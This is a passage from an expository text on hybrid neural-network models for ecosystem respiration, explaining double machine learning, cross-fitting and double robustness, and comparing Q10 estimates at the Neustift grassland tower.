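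The table gives the share of variation explained, averaged over five runs. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always predicting the average. "Smooth" and "straight" refer to two functions that keep the network's output from becoming negative. The smooth one is curved, and the straight one is made of straight lines. The ScIReN model has one layer of curves in the simple task and two in the harder one.

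| Model | Simple task: respiration | Simple task: base respiration | Harder task: respiration | Harder task: base respiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.968 | – | 0.946 | – |
| Hybrid, smooth | 0.972 | 0.818 | 0.948 | −0.265 |
| Hybrid, straight | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.949 |
| ScIReN, straight | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.993 |

All the hybrid models predicted respiration about equally well, but some recovered base respiration much better than others. In the harder task, the smooth hybrid explained 95% of the variation in respiration, but its estimate of base respiration was worse than a constant. Changing only the function that keeps the output positive, which ecologists would not regard as a scientific assumption, raised its score for base respiration from −0.265 to 0.949.

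Fan and colleagues scored base respiration rather than Q10. The two are closely tied because their product has to match the observations, so a model with nearly perfect base respiration and good predictions must have a Q10 close to 1.5. When a model gets base respiration wrong, the error is often a false dependence on temperature. Fan and colleagues saw this in the ordinary hybrids, which used temperature to calculate base respiration even though temperature had no effect on it.

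Some mistakes did show up in the predictions. In the harder task, a ScIReN model with a single layer of curves was too simple to produce the bend, and it explained only 65% of the variation in respiration. But a model that divides the temperature effect wrongly may still predict well. The hot records could in principle reveal a wrong division, because a network that has learned c^k only over the training temperatures will probably get c^k wrong outside that range, while the formula applies everywhere. In the simple task, however, the ordinary straight hybrid still matched ScIReN's score for respiration, so the test was too weak to distinguish them.

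ScIReN's selection of inputs depended mostly on its penalties. When Fan and colleagues removed the one that concentrates the model on its most important inputs, the score for base respiration in the harder task fell from 0.999 to 0.875, while the score for respiration only fell from 0.962 to 0.961. Without the penalty, the model gave too much weight to inputs that merely correlated with the true causes. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that ScIReN was also somewhat sensitive to its starting values and settings.

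The preference for few inputs worked because base respiration did not depend on temperature in the simulation. It has the same effect as leaving temperature out of the network, except that the penalty excludes it during training and the modeller does not state the exclusion beforehand. Suppose instead that warming increased base respiration by a factor of 1.2 for every 10 °C, on top of a Q10 of 1.5. The data would be identical to those from a system with a Q10 of 1.8 and no such effect. The penalty would favour this simpler but incorrect account, which would fit just as well.

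## How double machine learning estimates an effect in stages

Regularizing a neural network can distort a physical parameter trained alongside it, as dropout did to Q10 in the respiration simulations. Double machine learning (DML) estimates the parameter in a separate step, using two prediction models, and greatly reduces the effect of small errors in those models on the estimate.

### The partially linear model

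Econometricians usually write the problem as two equations:

Y = θD + g(X) + ε
D = m(X) + η

Y is the outcome, D is the treatment, and X contains the controls, the measured variables that may affect both. The unknown function g describes how the controls affect the outcome, and m gives the average treatment at each value of the controls. The noise ε averages zero for every combination of D and X, and η averages zero for every X. The model is called "partially linear" because it is linear in D, while g can have any shape. A hybrid model with a constant θ has this form if D is f(T). The Q10 model also has this form after taking logarithms.

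Researchers estimate m only because it describes how strongly the controls drive the treatment, which is the confounding they have to remove.

If g were linear, an ordinary regression of Y on D and X would give θ. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, you get the same number by regressing Y on X, then D on X, and then what is left of Y on what is left of D. Robinson (1988), in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*, extended this to an unknown g. Guessing a formula for g generally gives the wrong θ, however much data there is. Estimating everything flexibly eventually gives the right θ, but the error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the rate for a simple average of n observations. Robinson used flexible regressions to predict Y and D from X and an ordinary regression for the last step, and showed that the error in θ then shrinks at the 1/√n rate.

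According to Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, classical methods of this kind depended on knowing something about the shape of the unknown functions, such as their smoothness. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) extended the approach to general machine learning in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, published in a journal in 2018. They showed that random forests, neural networks and many other learners can make the two predictions, provided that the final step has a certain mathematical property and that the predictions for each observation come from models trained on other observations.

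### Why plugging in a learned g biases the effect

The obvious use of machine learning here is to train a learner on one part of the data to approximate g, subtract its predictions ĝ(X) from Y in the other part, and regress the result on D. This gives

θ̂ = Σ D·(Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ D²

Now replace Y by θD + g(X) + ε. With plenty of data the noise averages out, and what remains is

θ̂ − θ ≈ E[ m(X) · (g(X) − ĝ(X)) ] / E[D²]

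where E means the average over the population. The error in ĝ enters multiplied by m(X), which doesn't average out. If the learner underestimates g exactly where the treatment is high, the regression credits the shortfall to the treatment. Regularization tends to cause just this kind of error, because it flattens g everywhere in the same direction.

The bias is also first-order, meaning that halving the error in ĝ only halves the bias in θ̂. When the data grow a hundredfold, sampling noise falls tenfold, but the error of a flexible learner falls more slowly, perhaps threefold. The bias therefore grows relative to the noise, and a confidence interval computed without correcting for the bias shrinks around the wrong value.

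Chernozhukov and colleagues tested the plug-in estimate with a random forest in a simulation that should have been easy, since g was a very smooth function of a few variables. The estimates still clustered well above the true θ. *DoubleML* (2021), which describes an R package, shows a similar comparison over 1,000 simulated datasets.

### Regressing residuals on residuals

DML trains two learners. One predicts Y from X alone, which approximates ℓ(X) = E[Y | X], and the other predicts D from X, which approximates m(X). The differences between the observed and predicted values are the residuals. The estimate of θ is the slope of the Y residuals on the D residuals:

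θ̂ = Σ (D − m̂(X))·(Y − ℓ̂(X)) / Σ (D − m̂(X))²

If both predictions were perfect, the residual of D would be η and the residual of Y would be θη + ε, so the slope would be θ. The residual of D would contain only the part of the treatment that varies independently of the controls. In effect, the method compares observations that have the same controls but happened to receive different treatments.

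To see what imperfect predictions do, let a(X) = ℓ(X) − ℓ̂(X) be the error in predicting the outcome and b(X) = m(X) − m̂(X) the error in predicting the treatment. The residuals are then θη + ε + a(X) and η + b(X). Multiplying them gives six terms. Both η and ε average zero at every value of X, so their products with a(X) or b(X) vanish on average, and so does η times ε. What is left is

θ̂ − θ ≈ ( E[a·b] − θ·E[b²] ) / ( E[η²] + E[b²] )

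Every error in the numerator is now multiplied by another error, so halving both prediction errors cuts the bias to about a quarter. The general property is called Neyman orthogonality, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it in 1959. A small change in the learned functions, away from the true ones, has no first-order effect on the equation that determines θ.

The small system from the beginning shows how much this helps. In it, Z has variance 1, T = Z + noise and Y = T + 2Z + noise, so θ is 1, g is 2Z, m is Z and ℓ is 3Z. Suppose regularization makes each learner miss the same fraction of the function it estimates.

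| Share missed | Plug-in estimate | Residual-on-residual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.0002 |

The plug-in estimate of 1.50 is the earlier result from a network that learned Z instead of 2Z. DML hardly improves on it, since products of large errors are still large. DML's advantage appears once the learners are reasonably good. *It's Hard to Be Normal* (Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis, 2025) states that if the first-stage errors are of size e, the plug-in estimate has an error of order e + 1/√n, and DML has one of order e² + 1/√n.

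With 10,000 observations and noise of standard deviation 1 in both equations, the standard error of θ̂ is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If each learner is off by 0.1 on a typical observation, the product of the two errors is also 0.01. With a bias of one standard error, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 83% of the time. The squared term can add as much again when θ is 1, so the bias could reach 0.02. With first-stage errors of 0.05, the product is 0.0025, which is small compared with the standard error.

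The same arithmetic explains the usual rule that first-stage errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and its square, 0.01, matches the sampling noise. At n = 160,000, the noise is 0.0025, so the errors must be below 0.05. The first-stage learners can therefore be much less accurate than the final estimate, but they must keep improving as the data grow.

### Cross-fitting

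The algebra above assumes that the errors a(X) and b(X) are unrelated to the noise in the observations used to estimate the slope. This assumption fails if a learner was trained on those observations, because flexible learners partly memorize them.

Chernozhukov and colleagues give an artificial example in which the learner finds the true g but adds a small fraction of each outcome's deviation from it. With a fraction of 2.5% and 10,000 observations, this learner is excellent by the usual standards. But it has memorized 2.5% of the treatment's effect, and subtracting its predictions from the outcomes removes that part, so θ̂ is 2.5% too low. If θ is 1, the shortfall is two and a half standard errors, and a 95% interval misses the true value about 70% of the time.

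The solution is to train the learners on some observations and compute the residuals on others. Using half of the data for each task would waste information, so researchers use cross-fitting, swapping the roles of the parts and combining the results. With five parts, or folds, each pair of learners trains on 80% of the data and predicts the remaining 20%, so every observation has a residual from learners that were not trained on it.

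*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation that shows how much cross-fitting can matter. It uses a related problem with 200 instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only through the treatment. Only six of them predicted the treatment, and the true effect was zero. Boosted trees predicted the treatment from the instruments in 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each. Without cross-fitting, the average estimate was 0.37 and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02 and 95.9% of the intervals contained zero. The final step was orthogonal in both cases, so orthogonality alone did not prevent the bias.

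Cross-fitting also shows how well each learner predicts data it was not trained on, without any extra training. Researchers can use these results to compare several learners before they trust θ̂.

### The procedure

For a constant effect, the whole method takes the following steps.

1. Choose the outcome Y, the treatment D and the controls X from a causal graph. In a hybrid model, D is f(T), the treatment after the known formula has transformed it.
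2. Divide the observations at random into K folds of about equal size.
3. For each fold, train one learner to predict Y from X and another to predict D from X, using only the other folds.
4. In the held-out fold, subtract the predictions from the observed values to get the residuals of Y and D.
5. Pool the residuals from all folds and compute θ̂, the sum of their products divided by the sum of the squared D residuals.
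6. Let r be what remains of each Y residual after subtracting θ̂ times the D residual. The standard error is √(Σ D_res²·r²) / Σ D_res², where D_res is the residual of D, and the 95% confidence interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with new random folds and report the median estimate.

Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two in a variety of examples, probably because the learners have more data to train on. They prefer pooling the folds, as in step 5, to averaging a separate slope from each fold, because the denominator can be unstable in a single fold. Step 7 makes the estimate depend less on how the data happened to be split. They also propose widening the interval when the splits disagree. To do this, they add each estimate's squared distance from the median estimate to its variance, then take the median of the results.

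The standard error in step 6 does not account for errors in the learners. This is valid only because those errors enter the estimate as products of errors, which become negligible if the learners are accurate enough. End-to-end fitting gives no comparable standard error, because the spread of its results over repeated runs is not a confidence interval.

Researchers who build a hybrid model want g as well as θ, and Cohrs and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. The first needs no new training. It reuses the learners from step 3, since ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X) implies ĝ(X) = ℓ̂(X) − θ̂·m̂(X). The second trains a new learner on Y − θ̂·D. This learner may take inputs that the first stage excluded, even T itself. Because θ is already fixed, the learner can't shift T's effect between θ and g, as an end-to-end network can. But if it finds a further dependence on T, θ alone no longer describes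 the model's full response to T. Under either method, the theory's guarantees cover only θ̂, not ĝ.

### Effects that vary

The effect of a treatment may depend on the circumstances. Light, for instance, may do more for photosynthesis in a wet month than in a dry one. The first stage stays the same, and in the last step the researcher looks for a function θ(X) that makes

Σ ( Y_res − θ(X)·D_res )²

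as small as possible, where Y_res and D_res are the residuals. Any learner that can minimise this sum will do, including another neural network. It amounts to predicting the ratio Y_res / D_res from X while giving more weight to observations with a large D_res, because a ratio with a tiny denominator is mostly noise. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017) introduced this approach as the R-learner, with guarantees that tolerate mild errors in the first stage.

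The function θ(X) is harder to estimate than a constant θ, because fewer observations help estimate its value at any given X and its learner needs its own regularization. The simple confidence interval above applies to a constant θ.

When the effect varies, fitting a constant gives a weighted average. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) notes that each effect is weighted in proportion to how much the treatment varies at that value of the controls. Suppose the effect is 1 in one half of the data, where the treatment's variance given the controls is 4, and 2 in the other half, where that variance is 1. The constant estimate will be (4 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 1.2, although the plain average is 1.5. Two sites with identical physics but different weather could therefore yield different constants.

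### When the treatment model is wrong

Many descriptions of DML call it doubly robust. In the strong sense of the term, the estimate is right if either first-stage model is right, even if the other is badly wrong. *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026), a tutorial on the method, says more cautiously that DML shares "some of the same doubly robust properties" as two other well-known estimators.

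In the workshop paper *On Double Robustness in Double Machine Learning*, Valentin, Detommaso and colleagues (2025) point out that the strong claim is false for the residual-on-residual regression that many implementations use, which goes back to Robinson. That regression needs a correct treatment model, as the bias formula above shows. If the treatment model is right, b is zero and the whole bias disappears, even if the outcome model is wrong. If only the outcome model is right, a is zero, but −θ·E[b²] remains and pulls the estimate towards zero.

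In the small system, if the outcome model is perfect but the treatment model has learned nothing and always predicts the average, the residual of T is T itself. Its variance is 2 instead of 1, so the estimated slope is 0.5, half the true effect. If the treatment model learns half of the relationship, the estimate is 0.8.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also proposed another version, which Valentin and colleagues confirm is doubly robust. It subtracts an estimate of g instead of ℓ:

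θ̂ = Σ (D − m̂(X))·(Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ (D − m̂(X))·D

The bias here depends only on the product of the errors in m̂ and ĝ, so it is zero if either model is correct, however wrong the other is. In the small system, a useless treatment model and the correct g give an effect estimate of exactly 1.

The function g is harder to learn than ℓ. A learner can approximate ℓ by predicting Y from X, but g is the average of Y − θD at each X, so learning it requires a starting value for θ. One can take that value from the residual-on-residual regression. In the example with the useless treatment model, the starting value is 0.5, the learned g is 2.5Z instead of 2Z, and the new estimate is 0.75. Repeating the step gives 0.875, and further repetitions bring the estimate closer to 1. Double robustness is therefore available in principle, but a single pass may recover only part of the effect. Valentin and colleagues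 propose a third estimator, based on maximum likelihood, that is also doubly robust.

Double robustness also has a weaker sense, which concerns how fast errors shrink. *On Doubly Robust Inference for Double Machine Learning in Semiparametric Regression* (2021) explains that when only the product of the two learners' errors matters, one learner may converge slowly if the other is fast. The residual-on-residual version allows only the outcome learner to be slow, because the squared error of the treatment learner also matters. If the outcome learner's error is 0.2 and the treatment learner's is 0.02, the product is 0.004 and the squared treatment error is 0.0004, both below the sampling noise of 0.01. If the two errors are swapped, the product stays the same but the squared treatment error rises to 0.04, four times the noise.

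The squared term may be partly unavoidable. Jin and colleagues proved that for a yes-or-no treatment, no method that knows only how accurate the predictions of Y and D are can do better in the worst case. Their lower limit on the error includes the square of the treatment error. For continuous treatments with normally distributed noise of known variance, the squared term disappears and only the product remains.

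This matters for hybrid models because Cohrs and colleagues recommend the residual-on-residual procedure. They write that DML can give consistent estimates of the effect "even for erroneous estimators". That is true if the errors shrink quickly enough with more data or if the treatment model is right, but not if the treatment model stays wrong. Temperature and light follow strong and fairly regular daily and seasonal cycles, so when one of them is the treatment, the treatment model may well be easier to learn than the outcome model. But a researcher who leaves the hour of the day out of the controls would lose that advantage.

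### What researchers have to assume

DML takes the causal graph as given. Its estimate is a causal effect only if the controls include every confounder and no variable that opens a new spurious link, such as a collider. If Z is unmeasured, DML returns 2 for the small system, as ordinary regression does. Ahrens and colleagues stress that the method is useful only after researchers have defined the effect they want to estimate and understood the assumptions that connect it to the data.

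A badly measured confounder biases the estimate as a missing one does, but less severely. If a sensor records Z with added noise of the same variance as Z, even perfect learners can remove only half of the confounding variance, and the estimate is about 1.67. More data do not remove this bias, because the learners already predict as well as the noisy record allows. Soil moisture is a likely case, since a few probes often have to represent a whole root zone.

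The treatment must also vary in ways that the controls don't explain. The short proof in Hu and Simchi-Levi shows why. Multiplying Y by D − m(X) and averaging gives θ·E[η²]. Dividing by E[η²] then gives θ, which is impossible if E[η²] is zero. When E[η²] is small, the standard error grows, as it did when T was almost a copy of Z, but the bias can grow faster. Reducing the standard deviation of η from 1 to 0.1 cuts its variance, which the bias depends on, a hundredfold. If the treatment learner then has an error of 0.1 that is unrelated to the outcome learner's error, the estimate is only half the true effect. It is therefore good practice to look at the D residuals first.

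The learners must be accurate enough, and nobody can fully check whether they are. Ahrens and colleagues report that theory guarantees the required n^(−1/4) rate only under strong conditions, such as few controls mattering or the functions being smooth. No known method achieves this rate for an unrestricted function of many variables. Guarantees for tree-based learners often do not cover the default settings of popular software. In their re-analysis of a study of online labour markets, with text as a control, reasonable choices of learner gave estimates different enough to change the economic conclusion.

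The two learners should be chosen as a pair, because the bias in θ̂ depends on both together. The best pair need not consist of the best individual predictors, although choosing learners by how well they predict is sensible. Held-out error in predicting D is the variance of η plus E[b²], so a lower error means a better treatment model. Hu and Simchi-Levi separate each learner's error into the part that more data would remove and the part that comes from its limited flexibility, and they derive the best accuracy that any method could guarantee. If all the error comes from limited data and amounts to 0.2 for the outcome and 0.05 for the treatment, the usual DML analysis allows a bias of around 0.01, whereas the best attainable is around 0.0025, up to constant factors. Jin and colleagues constructed estimators in which first-stage errors enter as a cube or a higher power, and these are more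 accurate than DML when the treatment noise is independent of the controls and not normally distributed.

### Observations that are not independent

The standard theory assumes that observations are independent, but half-hourly measurements at one site are not independent. The temperature, light and instrument errors at 10:30 are much the same as at 10:00. This dependence raises two separate problems, and the choice of folds has received more attention than the other.

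With random folds, a learner can train on the observation at 10:00 and predict the one at 10:30, so it may have memorized some of the noise in the 10:30 observation. When the data cover many sites, a researcher can hold out whole sites, which Ahrens and colleagues describe as the usual approach to panel data. For a single long series, one remedy is to divide it into blocks of time and train without the predicted block or the blocks next to it. With five blocks, each pair of learners then trains on an average of 48% of the series.

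Ciganovic, D'Amario and Tancioni (2026), in *Double Machine Learning for Time Series*, developed an alternative for short economic series. They train on the longer stretch of data before or after the block, reversing time if that stretch comes after it, and leave out no buffer. This raises the share of the series used for training to 72%. The method assumes that the series looks statistically the same in reverse. That may be reasonable for some economic data, but not for river flow, which rises quickly after a storm and falls slowly. They also found that with many controls, the settings that predict best are not those that minimise the bias in θ̂, and that the gap between the two widens as the number of controls grows relative to the length of the series.

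Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, argue that folds designed to separate correlated observations are usually unnecessary. They proved that ordinary random folds still remove the bias from memorizing, as long as the dependence is weak enough and the learners' errors shrink fast enough. In their simulations, random folds did as well as the specially designed ones, and sometimes better. They think researchers have carried over a rule from cross-validation, where correlated folds make a model look more accurate than it is, whereas cross-fitting is meant to remove one particular bias from θ̂. Cao and Leung (2025), in *Neighborhood Stability in Double/Debiased Machine Learning with Dependent Data*, give conditions under which DML needs no cross-fitting at all. They wanted to avoid it because leaving out neighbours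 sometimes left them with very small training sets, particularly in networks.

Balkus and colleagues' argument is probably stronger when dependence fades quickly compared with the length of the record. A record of a few years with a strong seasonal cycle is further from meeting their conditions, because it contains only a few summers.

The standard error is the more serious problem, and no choice of folds solves it. The formula in step 6 treats every observation as independent. If the products D_res·r have a correlation of 0.9 from one record to the next, and that correlation decays geometrically with the time between records, 10,000 records carry about as much information as 530 independent ones. The true standard error is then 0.044 instead of 0.01. Ciganovic and colleagues replace the variance with a long-run variance, which adds up the correlations between records at different time lags.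 Researchers who apply the ordinary formula to half-hourly data will get intervals that are several times too narrow, even if θ̂ is unbiased.

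## The respiration model estimated in stages

Cohrs and colleagues take logarithms to put the Q10 model into the partially linear form that DML needs:

log R = log Q10 × (T − 15)/10 + log Rb(X)

The outcome is log R, the treatment is (T − 15)/10 and the effect θ is log Q10, so exponentiating the DML estimate gives Q10. The simulated Q10 of 1.5 corresponds to a θ of 0.405, and an error of 0.01 in θ changes Q10 by about 1%.

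Taking logarithms also suits the simulated noise. Cohrs and colleagues multiplied each value by a random factor, so the absolute errors are largest when respiration is high. After the transformation, the errors are about the same size throughout, which is when ordinary regression works best.

### The assumed graph

For the simulated data, the causal graph has arrows from season to both temperature and respiration, and an arrow from temperature to respiration. The controls for season are the smoothed curve of potential radiation and its rate of change. Both depend on latitude and date but not on the weather, so they are nearly the same every year.

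For the measured data, Cohrs and colleagues add vapour pressure deficit, the difference between how much water vapour air can hold at its temperature and how much it does hold. Warm air can hold more, so the deficit tends to rise with temperature, and a shortage of water slows respiration. The deficit is therefore a mediator, and controlling for it removes the part of the temperature effect that acts through dryness. They want Q10 to describe only the direct, immediate response to temperature, and they use base respiration to account for the influence of water.

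Suppose that 10 °C of warming raises respiration 1.5-fold directly and that the accompanying dryness lowers it by 10%. The estimate is 1.5 with the deficit among the controls and 1.35 without it. Both are correct, but 1.35 is the one that describes how respiration changes on warmer, drier nights.

The graph leaves out some likely influences, including soil moisture and mowing. Soil moisture complicates using the deficit as a control. If two nights have the same deficit, the air on the warmer night must hold more water, which suggests recent rain and moister soil. Q10 would then include some of the effect of moisture and come out too high. As for mowing, LTER-Austria's *Stubai (Master)*, a description of research sites near Neustift, reports that farmers cut the valley meadow around the tower three or four times a year. Cutting removes leaves that respire, and farmers who make hay prefer dry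 weather, which is often warm.

### Accuracy on simulated data

On the simulated data, DML needed fewer observations to settle on the true Q10 of 1.5 than the end-to-end fit did when temperature was not a network input. Its estimates also varied less between datasets at every sample size, and with small datasets their average was closer to 1.5. Random forests did especially well as first-stage learners, with very little bias at any sample size.

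The staging may not explain the whole gain, because DML also used logarithms. The end-to-end model predicts respiration itself, so if Cohrs and colleagues trained it on the usual squared error, the noisiest observations had the most influence. An end-to-end fit to log R would show how much the logarithm contributes, but they did not include one in their comparison.

The two methods differed more clearly with regularization. A dropout rate of 20% made the end-to-end estimates much worse, but the DML estimates were about as good as without dropout, and slightly better with small datasets. The pattern was the same with weight decay.

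For example, suppose again that summer is 10 °C warmer than winter, base respiration doubles between them and the true Q10 is 1.5. Half of the observations come from each season, and temperature varies within a season with a standard deviation of 4 °C. If regularization makes an end-to-end network miss 10% of the seasonal change in log Rb, the fitted Q10 is 1.56. If each of DML's two learners misses 10% of the seasonal change in its own target, the estimate is 1.52. When the share missed is 30%, the end-to-end network gives 1.70 and DML gives 1.63, so DML's relative advantage shrinks as the learners get worse.

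Cohrs and colleagues observed something similar when they raised the dropout rate to 30%. DML then had a bias that stayed constant as the sample grew, because the first-stage predictions no longer improved fast enough. Its estimates were still closer to the truth than the end-to-end estimates at every sample size.

DML takes more computation because it trains several learners. Cohrs and colleagues suggest that a single training run might eventually be enough, with the separate errors weighted so that the networks learn the first-stage predictions before the effect.

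### Measured respiration at Neustift

Without light there is no photosynthesis, so the net exchange of carbon dioxide that a tower records at night equals respiration. Cohrs and colleagues trained their models on the years 2003 to 2007. They used only measured values, which left about 10% of the night-time records, or 4,331 points. They ran each method with 100 random seeds. The table gives the average estimates beside the simulated results.

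| Method | Temperature as an input for base respiration | Simulated data (true Q10 is 1.5) | Measured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | no | settles on 1.5 | 1.32 |
| End-to-end | yes | 2.1 to 2.3 | 2.82 |
| DML | no | settles on 1.5 with fewer data | 1.41 |
| DML | yes | not possible | not possible |

DML gave 1.41 with either random forests or neural networks. The end-to-end estimates ranged from 1 to 2 without temperature in the network and from 2.5 to 3.5 with it. A researcher who saw only the runs with temperature would conclude that 10 °C of warming nearly triples respiration, and the agreement among 100 runs would seem to confirm it.

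The true Q10 at Neustift is unknown, so these results cannot show that 1.41 is a better estimate than 1.32. The spread across seeds is not a confidence interval.

A rough calculation indicates how uncertain the Q10 estimate is. *On the choice of the driving temperature for eddy-covariance carbon dioxide flux partitioning* (Lasslop, Migliavacca and colleagues, 2012) studied 90 towers, including Neustift, and found that the correlation between air temperature and the night-time flux within 12-day windows was typically about 0.3. If DML's residuals at Neustift have the same correlation, 4,331 independent points would give a 95% interval for Q10 of about 1.37 to 1.45, which excludes 1.32. But neighbouring half-hours are not independent. If the records carry only as much information as 433 independent ones, the interval is about 1.28 to 1.55, which includes 1.32.

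The logarithm also causes a problem with real data, because measurement noise can make a night-time flux negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. Most of these records will come from cold nights, when respiration is low. If a modeller drops them, the average flux of the remaining cold-night records is too high, which lowers the estimate of Q10.

### What removes the equifinality

Cohrs and colleagues list "circumventing equifinality" among DML's advantages, but the simulated results suggest that leaving temperature out of base respiration, rather than DML, solved the problem. End-to-end fitting also settled on 1.5 once temperature was out of the network. They call that an encouraging result for all hybrid modelling approaches in this setup.

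The causal graph alone does not determine Q10 either. Given the graph, controlling for season is enough to estimate how respiration responds to temperature. But the graph has only a single arrow from temperature to respiration, so it does not show how that response is divided between Q10 and base respiration. The equation determines the division by allowing temperature to act only through Q10.

DML cannot work without this exclusion. If temperature is among the controls, the treatment learner can predict it perfectly, leaving a residual of zero, and the formula for θ̂ becomes zero divided by zero.

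In practice no learner is perfect, so the software would still return an estimate. In the small linear system, where the true effect is 1, suppose that T is among the controls and each learner misses 1% of its target. The estimate is then 2, the same as in a regression that ignores the confounder. With 10,000 observations its standard error is about 0.7, so the researcher would probably notice a problem. If regularization makes the learners miss 10%, the estimate is still 2 but its standard error is only 0.07, which makes the wrong estimate look precise.

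A modeller can make the same mistake without adding temperature itself. Unless the air is saturated, vapour pressure deficit and relative humidity together determine temperature, so adding relative humidity to the controls at Neustift would leave almost no independent variation in temperature to learn from.

Once the modeller has made the exclusion, DML gives better estimates from small datasets, is much less sensitive to regularization and provides a standard error. Takeishi lists DML among the methods that suit particular kinds of hybrid model, along with one for models whose scientific and neural parts use separate inputs. The comparison fits the Q10 model well, because its separate inputs make Q10 identifiable.

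### Letting temperature back in

Cohrs and colleagues do not give up the possibility that temperature matters in other ways. After estimating Q10, they divide each measurement by the estimated temperature factor and train a new network on the result, this time with temperature among its inputs:

R / Q̂10^((T − 15)/10) ≈ NN(X, T)

Q̂10 is the estimate and NN is the network. Fixing Q10 does not remove the symmetry, because the complete model could predict just as well if someone fixed Q10 at 3 and retrained the network.

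DML's Q10 is distinctive because, after removing the influence of the controls, DML chooses the value that leaves no straight-line trend between temperature and what remains of log R. The network then has to learn only the departures from a simple exponential.

Suppose that warming from 5 to 15 °C multiplies respiration by 1.8 and warming from 15 to 25 °C multiplies it by 1.2. If the data cover both ranges equally, DML's estimate of Q10 is about 1.47. The refitted network then learns a factor of 1.22 for the colder range and 0.82 for the warmer one, which restores the true responses. Q10 here is an average over the temperatures at the site and describes neither range accurately. A researcher should check how much the refitted network's output changes with temperature before interpreting Q10 as the response to warming.

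Refitting also avoids a small bias in base respiration. Because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average, converting the first-stage estimate of log Rb back into base respiration gives values about 2% too low when the noise is 20%. A network trained on respiration divided by the temperature factor does not have this bias.

### Agreement with the published value

Cohrs and colleagues support their result by comparing it with a published Q10 of 1.41 ± 0.1. The source, *Global convergence in the temperature sensitivity of respiration at ecosystem level*, gives the value as 1.4 ± 0.1 in its abstract and reports no difference between climates or ecosystem types. The end-to-end fit that leaves temperature out gives 1.32, which is also within this range. The comparison is evidence against 2.82, but it can't distinguish DML from that fit.

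The published value came from a different statistical method. In *Time scale dependent parameter estimation*, the proposal for the 2010 study, Mahecha, Reichstein and colleagues argued that slow changes in biological activity easily distort estimates of respiration's fast response to temperature. They proposed splitting each series of measurements into slow and fast fluctuations and estimating the parameters separately for each. *Miguel D. Mahecha et al., 2010 Science paper*, the team's questions and answers about the study, explains that temperature drives respiration over days to weeks, while water and soil carbon act over months to years.

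This resembles DML with season as a control, since both methods compare short-term changes in temperature with short-term changes in respiration. Their agreement is evidence that exactly how the season is removed matters little. It is weaker evidence for the assumptions both methods share, such as the use of air temperature and night-time data.

Reichstein and Carvalhais, co-authors of Cohrs, also helped to carry out the 2010 study of 60 towers and presented it again in *On the Temperature Sensitivity of Respiration at Ecosystem Level* (2011), so they probably had a value near 1.4 in mind when they analysed Neustift. But Neustift was not on the list of towers proposed for the 2010 study, so the two results probably come from different measurements.

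Other published values differ. *Temperature thresholds of ecosystem respiration at a global scale* (2021) notes that some field studies found greater sensitivity at high latitudes, while global syntheses found similar sensitivity everywhere. *Differentiable Land Model Reveals Global Environmental Controls on Ecological Parameters* (2024) estimated a global average sensitivity of 1.78, but only for the respiration of microbes and other organisms that feed on organic matter, excluding plants.

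The most important criticism of the 1.4 figure came from Graf and colleagues, who argued in *Comment on "Global convergence in the temperature sensitivity of respiration at ecosystem level"* (2011) that it is too low as an average for all parts of an ecosystem, because fast changes in air temperature hardly penetrate the soil. If the soil warms by only 5 °C when the air warms by 10 °C, soil organisms with a Q10 of 2 increase their respiration by a factor of √2, or 1.41. An analysis based on air temperature would give a Q10 of 1.41. The 2010 team replied in *Response to comment on "Global convergence in the temperature sensitivity of respiration"* (2011) that the criticism did not change their main findings and that the proposed extension might make ecosystems harder to compare.

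Lasslop, Reichstein and colleagues later confirmed that air temperature gives lower sensitivities than soil temperature when both are fitted to the same night-time data. Air temperature can still be a reasonable choice for predicting fluxes at Neustift, since in grasslands it correlated better with the night-time flux than soil temperature did. But Lasslop and colleagues advise caution in using a sensitivity fitted to air temperature for climate projections, because long-term warming raises air and soil temperatures by similar amounts. In the example with a soil Q10 of 2, a lasting rise of 3 °C would increase soil respiration by 23%, while a Q10 of 1.41 would predict 11%.

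## Splitting a carbon flux into photosynthesis and respiration

The Q10 estimates for Neustift used only night-time records, when a tower's carbon dioxide flux is respiration alone. By day the plants also absorb carbon dioxide, and the tower measures only the balance:

NEE = −GPP + Reco

Net ecosystem exchange (NEE) is ecosystem respiration (Reco) minus gross primary production (GPP), the uptake of carbon dioxide through photosynthesis. Reco and GPP are both positive, so a negative NEE means that the ecosystem is absorbing carbon dioxide overall. Ecologists use the term "flux partitioning" for separating NEE into GPP and Reco.

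If NEE is −15 at noon in July, GPP could be 20 and respiration 5, or GPP could be 25 and respiration 10. Suppose one neural network calculates GPP and another calculates respiration. Adding the same function h to both outputs leaves every prediction of NEE unchanged, so no amount of NEE data can rule h out. GPP is zero in the dark, so h must be zero then too, but its whole daytime curve is undetermined, whereas only a single number was undetermined in the Q10 model.

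Glauch, Kroker and colleagues (2026), in *A process-informed deep learning biosphere model for ecosystem carbon flux partitioning*, report that their networks were hard to train because so many combinations of daytime photosynthesis and respiration produce the same net ecosystem exchange (NEE). The problem also occurs globally. According to *WOMBAT v2.S* (2025), photosynthesis and respiration are hard to separate using atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements because they have similar patterns in space and time.

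### The night-time and daytime methods

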